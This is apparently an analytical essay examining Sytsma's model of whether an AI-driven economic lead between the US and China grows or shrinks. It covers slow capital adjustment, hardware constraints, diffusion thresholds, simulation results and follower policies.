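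The gap between individual sites is larger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. That implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2, more than China's official national total in mid-2025. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028. At that pace, its capacity would take over a year and a half to double.

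Horinger uses only 170 megawatts of power, and electricity is unlikely to hold China back. China generates twice as much electricity as the United States, as CFR notes, while American developers wait for grid connections and face local opposition to new data centers. Money may not be China's main problem either. Private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, but the Chinese government has spent an estimated $900 billion over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology.

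China is mainly short of chips, partly because of American export controls. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work quickly, to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying these ratios gives Nvidia a yearly output of computing power about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Chinese developers who switch to domestic chips also have to work with buggy and poorly documented software, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

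The United States is therefore struggling mainly with power, construction and debt, and China with the supply of chips. Higher interest rates, slow reorganization and depreciation affect both. Depreciation will not help China catch up while its supply of new chips is so limited. If chips become obsolete in about five years, China has to match only what the United States has bought recently, but the gap is widest in recent production. The United States has about five times as much computing power installed as China, while Nvidia's output of new computing power in 2026 is about 200 times Huawei's. The national gap in new chips is smaller than that because Nvidia also sells to other countries and China has other suppliers.

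## Whether slow capital closes a lead or delays it

People who expect slow investment to shrink an early lead usually have something like this argument in mind:

1. Better technology raises income in full only after capital has grown to match it.
2. Capital grows slowly.
3. Meanwhile, the follower learns what the leader knows.
4. So the lead shrinks before the leader has had the full benefit of it.

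Sytsma makes a cautious version of this argument, describing the wait as a period when a follower might catch up technologically before the leader's advantage is entrenched.

The gap closes because of the third premise, that the follower learns the leader's technology. Slow capital affects how much the leader gains before the gap closes. In the bakery example, if the second bakery never learns the recipe, the first gets further ahead with every new oven, however slowly the ovens arrive. If the second bakery does learn the recipe, the lead shrinks even when the ovens arrive overnight.

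### The slow-capital rule

Sytsma's equations make this precise. With s for the fixed share of income that each bloc saves in the slow-capital case, and δ (delta) for the rate at which capital wears out, capital per person, k, grows at the rate

growth of k = s(y/k) − δ

where y is income per person. When capital is neither growing nor shrinking, s(y/k) equals δ. If the leader's income then rises by 1 percent while its capital stays the same, its investment also rises by 1 percent, and its capital starts to grow at 1 percent of δ. When both blocs save the same share, the log gap in capital, Δκ, therefore changes at the rate

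growth of Δκ = δ(Δy − Δκ)

The income gap Δy is itself a weighted sum of the capital gap and the productivity gap, which is the technology gap plus the deployment gap. Writing P for the productivity gap and substituting gives

growth of Δκ = δ(1 − α)(P − Δκ)

The capital gap moves towards the productivity gap at the rate δ(1 − α). With depreciation δ of 10 percent a year and a capital share α of 0.3, that rate is 0.07 a year. If the productivity gap stays constant, the difference between the two gaps halves in about ten years.

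The rule is an approximation that is most accurate for small gaps. If the leader's productivity suddenly rises by one log unit, its capital at first grows by about 10 percent a year under the exact equation, compared with 7 percent under the approximation, so the rule somewhat overstates the friction in this case.

Some evidence suggests that 0.07 is a reasonable figure for ordinary economies. McQuinn and Whelan (2006), in *Conditional Convergence Revisited*, derive a more general formula for the speed, (1 − α)(g + n + δ), where g is the growth rate of technology and n that of the workforce. Sytsma's rule is the special case in which g and n are both zero. Using data from 96 countries between 1960 and 2000, McQuinn and Whelan found that the ratio of capital to output moved towards its long-run level at about 7 percent a year, a little faster than their formula predicted. They constructed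 the capital figures from past investment and an assumed depreciation rate, but the estimated speed was at least as high as the formula predicted whether they assumed 4, 5 or 6 percent.

That estimate is much higher than the 2 percent a year that economists often quote for income convergence. McQuinn and Whelan argue that studies of income do not separate the adjustment of capital from changes in technology. Income depends on both, and technology grows at different rates in different countries, so studies that assume a common rate can make capital seem to adjust more slowly than it does. McQuinn and Whelan's estimate covers only how quickly a country builds the capital that suits its technology, so it is not evidence that followers acquire the leader's technology at 7 percent a year.

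The general formula also implies that capital adjusts faster in a faster-growing economy. If AI raised the growth of technology to 20 percent a year, with a constant workforce and the same depreciation, the adjustment speed would be 0.7 × 0.30, or 0.21 a year, and the half-life would fall from ten years to just over three. Old capital would soon be a small part of the total. But the formula assumes savings turn into working capital immediately. A power line that takes ten years to build would still take ten years, so a very fast-growing economy might run into delays the formula leaves out.

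### A lead that shrinks

Suppose the leader and the follower start with the same capital per person, and the leader suddenly gains a productivity lead of one log unit, which makes it about 2.7 times as productive. The follower then learns fast enough to halve this productivity gap every five years. The table shows the resulting log gaps when capital adjusts slowly and when it adjusts at once.

| Year | Productivity gap | Capital gap, slow capital | Income gap, slow capital | Income gap, fast capital |
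|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Slow capital narrows the initial income gap, with the leader's income at twice the follower's rather than 2.7 times. After about ten years, though, the gap is larger with slow capital than with fast capital. The leader stays at least 10 percent richer for more than 20 years with slow capital, compared with 17 years with fast capital.

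Both the leader and the follower build capital slowly. For the first ten years, the leader has too little capital for its technology. After that, the follower has learned so much that its capital is too small for its technology, and friction delays the new factories and equipment it needs. The income gap eventually halves about every ten years, the pace at which capital adjusts, even though the productivity gap still halves every five.

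The income gap, summed over all future years, is the same with slow capital as with fast capital. The capital gap starts at zero and returns to zero, so the years when it is smaller than the productivity gap must exactly offset the years when it is larger. In the first ten years, the leader misses about a fifth of the advantage it would have had with fast capital, but it recovers all of that later.

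If the follower learned nothing, the productivity gap would stay at 1.00. The leader's income would still start at twice the follower's, but it would rise to 2.3 times after ten years and eventually approach 2.7 times.

### A lead that grows

Now suppose feedback makes the productivity gap grow by 10 percent a year. The gap starts at 0.2, so the leader is about 22 percent more productive than the follower, and capital per person again starts equal. The next table shows how long the leader's income takes to reach various multiples of the follower's.

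| Leader's income, relative to the follower's | Years with fast capital | Years with slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12.4 | 14.5 |
| 10 times | 24.4 | 26.4 |
| 100 times | 31.4 | 33.3 |

Friction delays each of these income gaps by about two years but doesn't prevent any of them. In the long run, the capital gap is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.10), or 41 percent, of the productivity gap. The income gap is then 0.3 × 0.41 + 0.7, or 82 percent, of what it would be with fast capital. A gap that grows by 10 percent a year makes up the missing 18 percent in about two years.

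Slow capital gives a follower less extra time when the lead grows faster. The delay would be about three and a half years if the productivity gap grew by 2 percent a year, but only about seven months if it grew by 50 percent a year. Under this rule, the delay can never be much more than four years, however slowly the lead grows, as long as capital's share and the depreciation rate stay the same.

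In Sytsma's equations, slow capital can't turn a growing lead into a shrinking one. Technology and deployment determine how much general capital the leader wants, but the amount it has doesn't affect how fast the gap in either one grows. Diffusion acts directly on the technology gap and can make it shrink if it is strong enough. Sytsma's simulations are consistent with this, since about a fifth of the runs converge whether capital adjusts quickly or slowly.

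When hardware limits deployment and the leader's income pays for more hardware, slow general capital holds down that income and leaves less to spend on chips and data centers. The lead then grows more slowly, and the delay gets longer over time. But slow capital doesn't change the threshold between leads that grow and leads that shrink. At that threshold all the gaps are constant, so the capital gap has already caught up with the income gap, just as it would with fast capital.

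This result depends on leaving general capital out of the equations for technology and deployment. If firms had to rebuild their factories before they could use AI, slow rebuilding would hold back deployment, and the leader would learn less from experience. That might weaken the feedback enough to stop a lead from growing. Sytsma's model represents obstacles to deployment separately from general capital, so its result doesn't show what would happen if the same obstacle delayed both. The evidence on how long firms take to reorganize suggests that this could matter in practice.

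### When a delay changes the outcome

Even a two-year delay can change the outcome if the leader's advantage is brief. Suppose the leader has a productivity lead of one log unit for two years, and then the follower catches up in productivity all at once. If capital adjusts slowly, the leader has by then covered only 13 percent of the distance to the capital it wants, and it begins the third year about 4 percent richer than the follower. If the leader could have built all of that capital immediately, and the capital had depreciated at the usual rate after the lead ended, it would have begun the third year 35 percent richer, and half of that log gap would have remained ten years later.

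This example assumes that capital is quick to build and slow to wear out, but neither of Sytsma's two cases makes that assumption. With fast capital, the capital gap disappears as quickly as the productivity gap, so a short burst has no lasting effect. Real factories and power stations do outlast the technical lead that paid for them. Friction can therefore prevent a lasting gain for the leader if the burst ends before much of the building is done. In Sytsma's head starts of three months to two years, the leader could cover between 2 and 13 percent of the distance.

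A delay may also give the follower time to respond, for example by building its own hardware or restricting what it sells to the leader. In Sytsma's simulations, acting early generally works better than acting forcefully later. But slow capital also makes the technology gap harder to see from incomes. In the second example, suppose the follower acts when the leader's income reaches twice its own. With fast capital, it acts after 12.4 years, when the leader is also twice as productive. With slow capital, it acts after 14.5 years, when the leader is already 2.3 times as productive. The extra time therefore helps only if the follower watches technology and deployment instead of incomes. Sytsma also points out that the leader can use a longer contest to consolidate its position.

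Delay matters most if there is a threshold beyond which the leader can lock in its advantage. Suppose a leader with 2.5 times the follower's income could outbid it for almost all the world's new chips, and long contracts would then make the arrangement permanent. In the example of a shrinking lead, fast capital would keep the leader above this threshold for seven to eight months. With slow capital, the leader's income would never exceed twice the follower's, so its lead would remain temporary, even though slow capital has no effect on how fast the follower learns. In the example of a growing lead, the leader would still cross the threshold, but later.

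Sytsma's equations contain no such threshold, so they cannot rule this out. Anyone arguing for it would have to identify something the leader could do at a certain income but not slightly below it, and explain why the follower couldn't undo it. Showing that the leader was slow to build isn't enough.

### Friction as an obstacle to catching up

Most economists who study slow capital have used it to explain why poor countries take so long to catch up. In their standard case, a poor country has access to the same technology as a rich one but much less capital, which makes it an attractive place to invest. Verdier (2004) explains in *What Drives Long-Term Capital Flows?* that, under the standard theory, the poor country would catch up infinitely fast if investors could send their money there freely. The observed rate is only about 2 percent a year.

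Barro, Mankiw and Sala-i-Martin (1995), in *Capital Mobility in Neoclassical Models of Growth*, attribute the difference to limits on borrowing. A foreign bank can seize a factory it financed if the borrower defaults, but it can't seize an engineer's education. A country therefore has to pay for much of its human capital out of its own savings. Machines and skills also make each other more useful, so a shortage of skilled people reduces the return on foreign-owned machines and slows foreign investment in them too.

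Verdier's version of the model shows how much the borrowing limit matters. Let α be the share of income that goes to capital a country can borrow against, and η the share that goes to capital it must pay for itself. The speed of catch-up is then approximately

(1 − η/(1 − α))(g + n + δ)

If capital in this broad sense, including education, earns 80 percent of income, technology grows 2 percent a year, the workforce grows 1 percent and capital depreciates 5 percent, Verdier's exact formula gives a half-life of about 44 years for a country that can't borrow and about 26 years for one that can borrow to finance half its capital. Adjustment is instant only if the country can borrow to finance all of its capital. Barro and colleagues likewise found, in a 1992 version of their paper, that the theory fits the evidence even if a country can borrow to finance half or more of its capital.

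Money may not help much if the economy can't build quickly. Rappaport (2000), in *How Does Openness to Capital Flows Affect Growth?*, gives the example of American television stations, which needed as many as 700 tall towers to switch to digital broadcasting. In 1997 only about half a dozen crews knew how to build them. Together they had been putting up 10 to 15 a year, and training a new crew could take more than two years. At that pace the job would have taken about 50 to 70 years, however much the stations were willing to spend on steel.

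In Rappaport's model, the cost of each additional investment rises more and more steeply as the economy tries to invest faster. Opening up to foreign capital adds less than one percentage point to annual growth for a country at a fifth of its long-run income, and less than half a point for a country at three-fifths. Most of the foreign money pays for higher consumption now, because the country can't turn it into productive capital any faster. Rappaport adjusted the model to match the experience of developing countries, so the results show that slow investment could explain slow catch-up but don't measure its effect directly.

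The growth theorists and the people who expect slow capital to shrink a lead describe the same friction at different times. It holds back whoever has less capital than their technology calls for, which is usually the leader right after a breakthrough and the follower once the know-how has spread. A country that obtained the leader's best AI models tomorrow would still need chips to run them and trained staff to use them, and any delay in getting these would prolong the leader's advantage.

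### When the leader keeps the old technology

A leader may also fall behind because it has no reason to switch to a new technology. In *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) model a follower that overtakes the leader for this reason. Unlike Sytsma's leader, which wants new capital but can't build it quickly, theirs prefers to keep using the old technology. Their model has no capital, only labor, and the leader's long experience with the old technology and the high wages that came with it hold it back.

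In one model, two countries, Britain and America, produce food and manufactured goods. Manufacturers become more productive with practice, but the lessons spread only within their own country, and each technology offers less to learn as it matures. Britain has more practice in manufacturing and pays higher wages. Then someone invents a technology that will eventually be better than the old one, but at first is less productive than the old one is for experienced British manufacturers.

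Suppose British wages are 1.5 times American wages, and a beginner with the new technology produces 80 percent as much as a British worker with the old one. A British firm would lose by switching, since it would pay the same wages for less output. An American firm would produce 80 percent as much for 67 percent of the wages, so it could undercut the British firm. If beginners produced only 60 percent as much, nobody would adopt the technology. At 80 percent, American firms adopt it and improve quickly with practice, while British firms have little left to learn about the old technology. America eventually overtakes Britain, and its success with the new technology makes it vulnerable to the next one.

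Each British firm in this account acts rationally. It would be willing to let the others go through the unproductive early years and then use what they learned. Because every firm reasons the same way, the country never acquires the experience. Brezis and colleagues note that a well-informed government could therefore do better by paying firms to switch early.

A poorer country can overtake the leader in this way only if the wage gap is large, the new technology looks worse to experienced producers, experience with the old technology is of little use with the new, and the new technology turns out to be much better. Brezis and colleagues think the Dutch met these conditions in the eighteenth century, when they kept to shipping, banking and trade while the poorer English took up cotton spinning. In the figures they cite, Dutch income per person was about 53 percent above British income in 1700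 and 12 percent below it in 1820. Britain was 27 percent ahead of the United States in 1870 and 35 percent behind in 1950.

These reversals show that leaders can lose their position, but bad luck, wars or rigid institutions could have produced the same figures. Brezis and colleagues also suggested in 1993 that Japan might be overtaking the United States, but it never did in figures adjusted for price differences.

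The model fits the leading AI companies poorly as long as each new kind of AI model builds on the last, because their experience then remains useful. They also keep much of what they learn to themselves, unlike the firms in the model, so they have more reason to put up with a few unproductive years.

Old equipment can produce a similar reversal. Suppose an old type of machine costs $4 per unit of output to buy and $6 to run, and a new type costs $3 to buy and $5 to run. A follower with no machines chooses the new type, at a total cost of $8 instead of $10. A leader that has already paid for old machines keeps running them at $6. The leader loses nothing by this at first, and it can buy the new type when its old machines wear out. But if experience brings the follower's total cost below $6 before then, the leader will be behind and will still have to learn the new technology. In this case,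 slow turnover of capital does help close the lead, because it delays the leader from gaining experience with the new type while the follower improves.

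## When feedback overpowers diffusion

In the examples so far, the leader's productivity lead grew or shrank at a rate fixed in advance. In Sytsma's full model, that rate depends on how leads in technology, deployment and hardware affect one another. A lead grows if these effects add to it faster than diffusion and catch-up reduce it.

### Three linked gaps

The model has one equation for each gap:

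change in Δx = φ + λx Δx + β min(Δz, Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

change in Δh = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

Δx, Δz and Δh are the log gaps in technology, deployment and hardware, and Δy is the income gap. All changes are per year. The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, an outside advantage that soon fades. The table defines the other symbols and gives the range of values Sytsma tries for each.

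| Symbol | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How a technology lead changes by itself: it shrinks if λx is negative and grows if λx is positive | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| β | How much a deployment lead adds to the technology lead, through experience and data | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much a technology lead adds to the deployment lead, since better AI is worth using more | 0 to 1 |
| λz | How fast a deployment lead shrinks by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
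| τ | How strongly a lack of hardware holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much an income lead adds to the hardware lead | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| λh | How fast a hardware lead shrinks by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |

(β and φ had other meanings in the growth models described earlier.) Diffusion acts mainly through λx. Leaking know-how makes λx more negative, and AI that speeds up AI research makes it more positive.

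Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.5 in each of technology, deployment and hardware, with λx at −0.15 and β at 0.2. Diffusion reduces the technology gap by 0.075 a year, while the leader's greater experience with deployed AI adds 0.10. The gap therefore grows by 0.025 a year despite diffusion.

Because of the "min" in the technology equation, the leader learns only from AI it runs. If it plans a larger deployment lead than its hardware lead allows, the excess adds no learning, and τ brings the planned lead back down.

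### The threshold with ample hardware

In the model, hardware is ample when the deployment gap is no larger than the hardware gap. Technology and deployment then affect each other, and hardware affects neither.

Once the head start has faded, a technology lead of Δx adds ρΔx a year to the deployment lead, which loses |λz|Δz a year by itself. (The bars mean the size of a number without its sign.) The deployment lead therefore tends towards ρΔx/|λz|. A deployment lead of that size adds βρΔx/|λz| a year to the technology lead, while diffusion removes |λx|Δx. The technology lead shrinks if diffusion removes more than experience adds, which requires

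λx λz > βρ

In practice the deployment lead is always adjusting toward a level that is itself changing, but this doesn't affect the threshold, because both gaps are constant there.

Convergence also requires λx + λz to be negative. Otherwise two positive values could satisfy the inequality, because their product is positive, even though each gap would grow on its own.

The left side of the inequality measures how fast the two leads wear away, and the right side measures how strongly they reinforce each other. Sytsma calls the reinforcing loop a development flywheel. It can make a lead grow even if technology diffuses, so a leader doesn't need self-improving AI to pull away.

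### The threshold with binding hardware

When the leader wants a larger deployment lead than its hardware lead allows, realized deployment equals hardware capacity. If capital adjusts fast and costs the same in both blocs, the income gap is Δx + Δh.

Better technology can no longer raise realized deployment directly. It has to raise income first, and the leader then has to spend the income on hardware. Each year the hardware lead gains μ(Δx + Δh) and loses |λh|Δh, so it tends towards μΔx/(|λh| − μ), provided that |λh| is larger than μ. Putting this into the technology equation gives the condition for convergence:

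λx(λh + μ) > βμ

The sum λx + λh + μ must also be negative, for the same reason as before, and τ must be larger than λz so that intended deployment can't grow without limit on its own. Sytsma's values of λz are all negative, so the condition on τ always holds for them.

Neither ρ nor λz appears in the main inequality. A leader without spare hardware can't expand deployment, no matter how attractive better AI makes it.

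### A case in which hardware reverses the direction

In Sytsma's "stable gap" example, all three λ values are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05.

When hardware is ample, βρ (0.08) exceeds λxλz (0.0225), so the lead grows. Its long-run growth rate is −0.15 + √0.08, or 0.133 a year, and the log gap doubles about every five years. When hardware is a binding constraint, βμ (0.010) is less than λx(λh + μ) (0.015), so the lead shrinks, and the log gap eventually halves about every 32 years.

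The next table tracks the leader's income as a multiple of the follower's when capital adjusts quickly and the leader starts 0.2 ahead in technology, deployment and hardware.

| Year | Ample hardware | Binding hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 355 | 1.3 |

The two columns use the same values for diffusion, learning and reinvestment. They differ because a technology lead raises deployment at a rate of 0.4 when the leader has spare hardware, but only through income, at a rate of 0.05, when the leader has none. The name "stable gap" is slightly misleading, since the lead slowly shrinks toward parity. It loses less than a third of its size in 20 years, so it looks almost constant on a chart of that length.

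The ample-hardware column also assumes more hardware than the model provides. By year 20, the leader would need about 31 times as much hardware as the follower to support its deployment. But under the hardware equation, the income from this path would sustain a hardware gap only about 30 percent as large as the deployment gap. Hardware would start to limit deployment almost immediately, and the lead would follow the right-hand column unless the leader got chips and power another way, such as through a government building program.

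A lead in this model eventually shrinks if either the condition for ample hardware or the condition for binding hardware holds. The leader learns and earns only from realized deployment, which can't exceed the deployment it wants or the amount its hardware can run, so its lead can't outgrow either limit. To pull away indefinitely, a leader needs both strong feedback from technology to deployment and enough reinvestment to keep its hardware lead growing.

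Sytsma describes hardware constraints as potential moats, because a leader can spend its extra income on infrastructure that its rival can't afford. This can happen in the equations, but the leader's growing stock of hardware protects it, and the constraint itself only slows it down. If the lead is growing while hardware limits the leader's progress, it would grow at least as fast with ample hardware.

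### General capital does not move the threshold

Unlike a hardware bottleneck, slow adjustment of general capital changes the timing of a lead but not its direction. This holds even when hardware is the limiting factor and slow adjustment leaves the leader with less income to spend on chips.

Sytsma's stability analysis for this case reduces to a cubic equation whose constant term simplifies to

δ(1 − α)[λx(λh + μ) − βμ]

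The part in square brackets is positive exactly when the fast-capital condition for convergence holds. Depreciation δ and labor's share 1 − α are both positive, so the whole term has the same sign as the bracketed part. The cubic's other stability conditions hold whenever λx is negative and this term is positive. A lead therefore converges with slow capital if and only if it converges with fast capital.

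In the stable-gap case with binding hardware, slow capital adjustment prolongs the lead. With depreciation at 10 percent, the half-life of the lead rises from about 32 years to about 45, because the capital gap shrinks slowly and keeps supporting the leader's income and hardware spending.

RAND's summary therefore wrongly lists slow capital alongside diffusion as a force that can bring about convergence. The study's conclusion makes a different mistake in stating that capital frictions and hardware constraints affect "the tempo of competition but not its direction". This is true of general capital, but the stable-gap case shows that hardware constraints can affect the direction too.

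A state that wanted to stop a rival from pulling away would only delay it by making ordinary factories harder for the rival to build. Limiting the rival's chips or electricity could stop it from pulling away, if its reinvestment was weak enough.

### Four thousand runs

To see how often leads grow, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, with 500 runs for each combination of four head-start lengths and two speeds of capital adjustment. The simulation drew every parameter independently, with all values in its range equally likely, and followed the gaps for 20 years.

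Sytsma counted a run as convergent if its parameters met the stability conditions, and among the rest singled out runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. That requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years. If a leader that far ahead spent a tenth of its income on hardware, its hardware budget would be ten times the follower's entire income.

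| Head start | Convergent, fast capital | Convergent, slow capital | 100-fold gap, fast capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

About 21 percent of runs converge whether capital adjusts quickly or slowly, and the small differences are consistent with chance. A longer head start doesn't change this share either, because the stability conditions don't depend on the size of the lead. The speed of capital adjustment and the length of the head start do affect how many runs reach a 100-fold gap before they end. On average, 54 percent reach it with fast capital and 47 percent with slow capital.

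Hardware matters much more to the direction. With parameters drawn from these ranges, about 20 percent of runs would meet the convergence conditions if hardware were always a binding constraint, but only about 5 percent would if it were always ample. Most of the convergence in the simulations therefore depends on hardware limiting the leader.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx, which Sytsma classifies as an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached it through reinvestment in hardware, and only two through the development flywheel alone. Sytsma's shorter essay gives a median time of about 10 years for the runs with a positive λx and about 14.5 years for the rest. The quickest run took about three years.

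The flywheel is so rare because it tends to outgrow the available hardware. Many runs start with ample hardware but reach the hardware limit as deployment expands, and the leader then depends on reinvestment to maintain its trajectory.

### How much the ranges decide

These percentages are not probabilities, so they do not mean that a leader in AGI has about an even chance of becoming 100 times as rich as its rival. Sytsma warns against treating the results as forecasts, and the ranges show why.

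The most important choice is the range of λx, because every run with a positive λx diverges. λz is always negative, so a positive λx makes the product λxλz negative, and it can't exceed βρ. With binding hardware, a positive λx could satisfy the main inequality only if λh + μ were also positive, but then the condition on their sum would fail. The simulation draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of runs should have a positive λx and diverge whatever the other parameters are. The top of the range comes from estimates of how much automating AI research could speed up software progress.

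The results differ sharply depending on whether λx is negative or positive. About 1,500 of the 4,000 runs should have a negative λx. Around 56 percent of these converged, and only 5 percent reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive λx, none converged and 78 percent reached a 100-fold gap. The overall share of runs that converged therefore mostly reflects how Sytsma weighted negative and positive values. If λx had ranged from −0.30 to 0.30 instead, about 28 percent of all runs would have converged.

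Current evidence is not enough to determine the weighting. *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) predicts that discoveries made with AI will spread rapidly to America's rivals, which would lower λx. But AI systems are also beginning to automate research, which would raise it.

The 96 percent share of runs attributed to an intelligence explosion probably overstates how much extreme divergence depends on AI improving itself. Sytsma counts any run with a λx above zero, including a run with a λx of 0.01 and such strong feedback from deployment that deployment causes nearly all of the divergence. Sytsma acknowledges that other feedbacks may contribute to these runs.

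About 28 percent of all runs diverge without reaching a 100-fold gap, and in these the leader's income averages only 1.3 times the follower's at year 20. An average three-month head start would produce nearly as large a lead without any feedback. A 30 percent lead after two decades hardly seems like a decisive economic advantage. The mathematical test identifies whether a gap will eventually widen or narrow, but a follower has plenty of time to respond if the gap takes a century to become large.

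### How strongly deployment improves AI

The ranges for β and ρ also make divergence more likely. Both are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so their product averages 0.25. When λx is negative, λxλz averages about 0.034, so the average feedback with ample hardware is more than seven times as strong as the forces opposing it.

Sytsma had some evidence for the opposing forces. The range for λz is based partly on how quickly smartphones spread, and the range for λh on how long chip plants and data centers take to build. Sytsma had no comparable evidence for β and ρ, and chose wide ranges to avoid ruling anything out. But because these ranges start at zero, widening them raises their midpoints and so favors stronger feedback. At the midpoint of 0.5, a leader that deploys twice as much AI as its rival would gain another 41 percent in relative technology every year from experience alone.

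Some feedback of this kind exists. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a system for conversational AI in which the developer releases a model, logs millions of user interactions, selects and labels the useful ones, and trains the next version on them. But the developer's aim was to make the models more engaging and easier to steer, which is different from making workers more productive across an economy.

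Economists' models of the effect give very different values for β. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) assumes that experience makes a model cheaper to adapt to particular uses but doesn't improve the underlying model. If experience had no other effect, β would be zero, the flywheel and the hardware loop would both disappear, and a lead would shrink whenever λx was negative.

β may also fall as experience accumulates. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026) models firms whose products, such as robots, improve with data from use. Keeping the data private gives a large and lasting advantage only if more data continues to help well beyond the amount a firm collects by itself. If learning levels off early, the advantage is small. In the stable-gap case, a fall in β from 0.2 to 0.05 would be enough to make the lead shrink even with ample hardware. A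 leader might then pull away for several years and lose ground after that, which can't happen in Sytsma's model because β never changes.

Zhang and Zhang model competition between companies and reach a result closer to Sytsma's. In their model, evenly matched firms stay level only if the value of user data fades faster than new data improves the firms' AI. Otherwise, a small lead grows until one firm takes the market. This threshold depends on the same unmeasured quantity as Sytsma's.

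### What a follower could do

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could stop a lead from becoming extreme. In each run that had reached a 100-fold gap, the follower adopted a policy when the leader's income first reached five times its own and kept it in place until year 20.

The first of the two policies, "full-stack denial," is meant to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware. Its medium version cuts β and μ by 20 percent, raises τ by 40 percent, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. The second, "ecosystem containment," is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other markets, for example through technical standards and procurement rules. Its medium version cuts β by 10 percent and ρ by 20 percent, and lowers λz by 0.02. For both policies, these changes are half as large in the weak version and one and a half times as large in the strong version.

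| Policy | Strength | 100-fold gap avoided, positive λx | 100-fold gap avoided, negative λx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When the gap still reached 100-fold, strong denial delayed that point by an average of 1.3 years if λx was positive and 6.9 years if λx was negative.

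The threshold for binding hardware helps explain why containment does so badly. Two of its three measures act on ρ and λz, which don't affect whether a lead grows or shrinks once hardware binds. Denial's increase in τ doesn't affect this either, but denial also changes four quantities that do.

In another of Sytsma's example cases, all three λ values are −0.2, β and ρ are both 0.9, and μ is 0.1. With binding hardware and fast capital, the log gap doubles about every 4.5 years. Medium containment lengthens this to about 5 years, and medium denial to between 12 and 13. With strong denial, the gap would take more than a century to double. The lead would still be growing, but slowly enough to give the follower several generations to respond.

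The policies do poorly when λx is positive partly because they are small. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while the simulation draws positive values of up to 0.5, so the policy can't make λx negative in most of these runs. The simulations show only that intelligence explosions resist interventions of this size, though Sytsma concludes that they generally resist intervention. If a state could cut λx by 0.3, the policy might work much better.

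It is also unclear how a follower would carry out full-stack denial. The policy includes tight controls on advanced computing hardware, similar to those the United States, as leader, has used against China. A follower could impose them only if it controlled something the leader needed and could not replace.

### Whether acting early matters more than acting forcefully

Sytsma's main lesson from these tests is that early action works better than stronger action later. This is best supported when λx is positive. In that case, strong denial avoided a 100-fold gap about 25 percent of the time if the follower acted early, but the success rate fell quickly as the follower waited. When λx was negative, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points. The strength of denial also mattered a great deal, since moving from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap raised the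 success rate from 30 to 93 percent.

The advantage of acting early comes largely from the 100-fold finish line and the 20-year limit. Once the head start has faded, doubling all the log gaps also doubles their yearly changes, so a policy that shrinks a small lead will shrink a large one at the same proportional rate. A policy that doesn't shrink the lead only slows its growth, so it matters how far the leader still is from the finish line.

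Suppose the log gap doubles every five years. A leader that starts with twice the follower's income takes nearly 14 years to reach 100 times the follower's income, while a leader that starts with five times takes less than eight. A follower that acts when the ratio is two therefore has more time for a partial remedy to delay the 100-fold gap beyond year 20.

In reality there are stronger reasons to act early. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income may be unable to afford its own chip industry or to persuade other countries to restrict their trade with the leader. The simulations leave this out by making the same policy available at every income gap, at no cost to the follower.

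### What the model leaves out

Some of the simplifications Sytsma lists could matter as much as the parameter ranges. The model has only one kind of hardware, but a shortage of chips may limit the training of new AI models while a shortage of electricity limits their use, and a leader could be short of one and have plenty of the other. Innovation in the model also proceeds smoothly, without the chance breakthroughs that might put the follower ahead.

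The model leaves out trade between the two blocs, which might strengthen or weaken a lead. A follower that buys AI services from the leader could become richer without building its own systems, but might then have less reason to learn to build them. The model also includes no other countries, so neither bloc can gain allies. It assumes that AI systems always do what their owners intend, so a leader never has to slow down to keep them under control.

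The model's test for a hardware shortage is also peculiar, because it compares the leader's deployment lead with its hardware lead, not whether either side has enough chips. If the leader has twice as much hardware as the follower and wants to deploy twice as much AI, hardware counts as ample even if both have customers waiting for capacity. This is reasonable for comparing the two sides, but it means a worldwide chip shortage does not by itself put the model in its binding-hardware case.

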